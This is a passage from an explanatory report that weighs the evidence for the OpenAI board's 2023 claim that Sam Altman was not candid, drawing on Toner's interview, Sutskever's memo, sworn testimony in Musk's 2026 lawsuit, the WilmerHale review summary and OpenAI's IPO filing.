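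The board gained that expertise later. By May 2026, according to GeekWire, the directors included Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general. In July, OpenAI added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September it added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. Christiano joined the safety committee that Kolter leads, which has the final say on releasing new models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). He wrote on joining that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

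Two of the initial board's three members, Taylor and D'Angelo, were still serving in May 2026. The third, Summers, resigned in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That board is now the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which has held a minority stake in the for-profit company since the October 2025 restructuring.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, after less than eight months, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI. It said the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary. The seat was a poor measure of Microsoft's influence. In the November 2023 text thread, Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann as a director, and he testified that he had objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Musk's lawyers presented the thread as evidence of control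 over the nonprofit. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions.

Altman and Sutskever discussed a continuing role for Sutskever at OpenAI, but he left in May 2024 and Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist (CNN, 2024). The following month, Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence (Fortune, 2024).

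## The reasons left out, as given since

In May 2024, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, Toner became the first of the four directors to describe publicly and at length what Altman had done. Most of the other detailed accounts were given under oath. Lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley, and in May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, heard their testimony, on video or in person, and then Altman's.

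### Toner's examples

Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases engaged in "outright lying to the board", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Her best-known example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the board learned about on Twitter.

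She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the court played on May 6, 2026. She said she had found out from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that she concluded Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director in 2022, testified in person that the "entire board" had expressed "extreme concern" about a launch of that size without any communication.

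Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Lopatto also noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But Toner, who has no obvious stake in Musk's case, agrees with her on this point. Both women describe Altman's silence about the launch, and neither says he gave the board false information about it. How serious that silence was depends partly on how important the launch looked beforehand, and few people foresaw what ChatGPT would become.

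Toner gave two more examples in the interview. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies under OpenAI's name, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. This last example fits the November 17 accusation best, because it involves inaccurate information given directly to the board about something the directors were supposed to supervise. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026), a TechCrunch report, lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags.

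Toner's final example concerned a paper she co-published in October 2023, which portrayed Anthropic's approach to AI safety more favourably than OpenAI's. She said Altman then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board, while the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

In his deposition, Sutskever, one of the four people who removed Altman, called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He had discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman and at one point supported it. Altman therefore had an arguable reason for wanting her gone, though that doesn't settle whether he lied to other directors to achieve it. Toner also had a personal stake, since she was describing an attempt to end her own directorship.

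### The Sutskever memo

Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". In his October 2025 deposition, he said this had clearly been his view at the time and that he had told the independent directors so before sending them the memo. He also testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

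The memo is 52 pages long, but Farrow and Marantz say Sutskever compiled about 70 pages of material. The most likely explanation is that he also sent the directors a similar memo criticising Brockman. Its length is not public, but the two could easily total 70 pages.

The screenshots Murati supplied for the memo included texts between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. Some of what she told Sutskever was second-hand. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator Altman used to run, had "pushed out" Altman for similar behaviour, relying on Murati's account of a conversation she had had with Lightcap. Sutskever testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me."

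Sutskever witnessed one episode directly, though. He said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then a senior researcher, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run", and he counted this as lying. Other entries describe poor management more than dishonesty. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever faulted Altman for not taking a position when Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that Altman should have rejected these conditions. If so, Altman was indecisive, which is a failing in a chief executive but not a lack of candour.

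Amodei also compiled notes on Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz describing the insiders' memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei's notes are a second source for the general complaint, but he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors.

*Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sutskever testified on May 11, 2026, that he had spent months gathering evidence. In his deposition he had called the process before the removal "rushed". Both statements can be true if he collected material slowly and the directors then acted on it quickly. He also described the removal as a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass. He estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion. That gave him little financial reason to testify against the company's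 chief executive, which makes his evidence on Altman's honesty somewhat more credible.

### The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

One section of the memo was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The DSB was the deployment safety board, an internal OpenAI body that reviewed new models before release. Jason was Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer. The dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of OpenAI's main model, needed the board's review.

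Murati described what was evidently the same episode in a video deposition played in court on May 6, 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go to the safety board. She then checked with Kwon. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*.

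Sutskever knew much less about the episode than his heading suggested. He conceded in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. When asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there, he said he had believed at the time that he knew the answer, but now realised that he had not. He added that he had learned no new facts that changed his view of the matter, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

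The evidence on this episode is better now than when the board acted. Murati's testimony is a first-hand account of what Altman and Kwon each told her. Her "no" shows that she considered Altman's statement false, but not why he made it. He could have misunderstood the lawyers, or their advice could have changed. But Murati also testified that Altman was at times deceptive with her and others. The directors could have learned in one conversation with Kwon what advice he had given, although approaching him would have put their secret at risk.

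The episode also fits poorly with the board's published statement. On November 17 the board accused Altman of a lack of candour "in his communications with the board", but in this case he allegedly misled an executive. The same is true of much of the memo.

| What Altman allegedly did | Who alleges it | Form of the account | Whom he left uninformed or misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched ChatGPT without notice | Toner, Zilis | Interview (Toner, 2024); sworn testimony (both, 2026) | The board |
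| Failed to disclose that he owned the Startup Fund | Toner | Interview, 2024 | The board |
| Gave inaccurate information about safety processes | Toner | Interview, 2024 | The board |
| Lied in order to remove Toner as a director | Toner | Interview, 2024 | Other directors |
| Misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, Sutskever | Sworn testimony (Murati, 2026); memo (Sutskever, 2023) | Murati |
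| Gave conflicting accounts of how OpenAI would be run | Sutskever | Memo, 2023; deposition, 2025 | Pachocki and Sutskever, who was also a director |

Of the four allegations about the board as a body or its other members, the one about the ChatGPT launch has the clearest sworn support. The directors could reasonably have inferred that a chief executive who misled his deputy would mislead them too, and Toner's examples suggest that they thought he had. But the board did not publish that inference, and there is less public evidence of lies told to directors than the memo's length implies.

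### The directors' testimony in 2026

Toner's sworn account was more general than her interview. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes her as saying that there was "no one single cause" and that the pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Resisting oversight goes beyond a lack of candour, since a chief executive can tell his directors the truth and still obstruct them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports her as saying that the directors were routinely uninformed about major developments.

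The next day the jury heard a former director, most likely McCauley, describe a "toxic culture of lying" at OpenAI. The witness had voted to remove Altman and blamed his pattern of deception for the culture, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). This accusation is more serious than the one made on November 17 because it concerns Altman's effect on the whole company.

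Zilis told the court about another concern, a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Helion had no finished product, and she said the idea "felt super out of left field". In her reported testimony, she questioned the judgement behind the deal but did not say that Altman had hidden his investment. Her testimony therefore supports a complaint about conflicts of interest more than one about candour.

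### Altman's reply and Murati's reservations

Altman denied the accusation under oath on May 12, 2026. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, blaming "misunderstandings". Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, had opened the cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was "completely trustworthy". According to DW, Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said that Altman was not. Altman replied that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations.

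Altman denies intending to deceive. That directly contradicts Toner's claim of outright lying and the opening of Sutskever's memo, but not the November 17 post, because a chief executive can fail to be "consistently candid" through carelessness or forgetfulness. Even if Altman was sincere throughout, the directors could have been right that they were not getting the information they needed.

Altman's talk of misunderstandings also deserves more weight than his critics tend to give it. The directors removed him without first raising their examples with him, so he could not explain or correct them. Toner replies that he always had an explanation. She may be right, but some of his explanations may have been true, and the directors did not test them one last time.

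Murati's testimony partly supports both sides. She said she was concerned that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite to another person", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her as saying that he was "creating chaos". Asked whether she had found him candid, truthful and honest with her by the autumn of 2023, she answered, "Not always." She agreed that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and had set executives against one another.

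But she also described her criticism as "completely management related". She said she had a very hard job in a complex organisation and was asking Altman to lead with clarity and not undermine her. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, and wanted him back because she feared for the company's survival. Her complaints continued after he returned. Robertson and colleagues report her saying that he still put off difficult decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

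Murati, the directors' most important source, shared much of their view of Altman but disagreed with them about what to do. Her disagreement seriously weakens the case for removing him, but it weakens the accusation against him less. She was judging which chief executive OpenAI could survive with, while the directors had to judge whether they could supervise Altman. Someone could consistently believe that he was often untruthful and that removing him was still a mistake. Murati now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her some reason to criticise Altman but none to say that OpenAI needed him.

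### What the WilmerHale review found

OpenAI's new board gave its own answer much earlier, in March 2024, when OpenAI announced that the WilmerHale review was complete and that the board had "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. The announcement ended with a summary of the findings, released by Taylor and Summers's committee. The summary is an unsworn company document.

According to the summary, the lawyers examined the November 17 post and concluded that it "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This means the directors published their real reasons, which rules out the theory that "not consistently candid" was a cover for something else. The conclusion does not cover whether those reasons were correct, and the summary contains no finding on whether Altman was candid.

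The summary attributes the removal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". This wording assigns no blame and resembles Lightcap's "breakdown in communication" of November 18, 2023. The summary mentions only Altman on this point, but Taylor described to reporters a breakdown between the old board "and Sam and Greg", as quoted in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

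WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. It found that the directors had expected the removal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Later testimony, including some from the directors themselves, has supported these findings.

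The most quoted finding is that the old board acted "within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct mandates removal only if it leaves a board no choice, and most conduct for which boards dismiss chief executives falls well short of that. Altman's supporters can easily read the second half of the finding as an acquittal, but the whole finding is consistent with the removal having been either reasonable or foolish.

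Toner's complaint about safety processes and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo need not contradict the summary's finding, or Shear's similar denial, that safety concerns prompted the removal. The directors may have worried about whether they could believe Altman on safety, rather than about safety itself. The summary's wording obscures that distinction, and a reader in 2024 would not have known from it that safety reviews were involved at all.

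In a joint response, Toner and McCauley said they had told WilmerHale's investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, which put the accusation in much stronger terms than OpenAI's summary did. In May 2024 they argued in The Economist that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

The other dispute is about disclosure. Farrow and Marantz reported in April 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, in which the company said only that the firm "briefed the Special Committee several times". But the statement also presents a "summary of findings", which most readers would take to be a summary of a document. If no report exists, outsiders have no longer text to compare with the summary. Zilis testified that the firm's failure to tell the public what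 had really happened concerned her "more than anything else" about the aftermath. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been "too removed" to judge the integrity of the investigation.

On the day it announced the result, the new board strengthened OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It did not connect either measure to Altman. Both would still help with problems the old directors had described, because a board cannot check a chief executive who is its only source of information.

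### The verdict and OpenAI's share offering

Musk's lawsuit put most of this evidence on the public record, but the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had been candid with his directors. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a profit-seeking business, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to restore OpenAI's nonprofit status and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. His lawyers used the events of November 2023 largely to attack Altman's credibility.

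In May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. That finding decided the case regardless of the merits of his claim, so the jury did not rule on the testimony about Altman's honesty. The claim itself concerned what the defendants did with a charity, and jurors could have found for Musk on the merits without deciding who told the board what.

OpenAI may soon have to describe these events again. On June 8, 2026, it disclosed that it had confidentially filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. It does not appear to have released a public version by early December. A public prospectus would have to set out the risks of investing in the company, and US securities law would make OpenAI liable for material misstatements and omissions in it. OpenAI's lawyers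 would therefore have to decide whether investors need to know that a past board lost confidence in the current chief executive.
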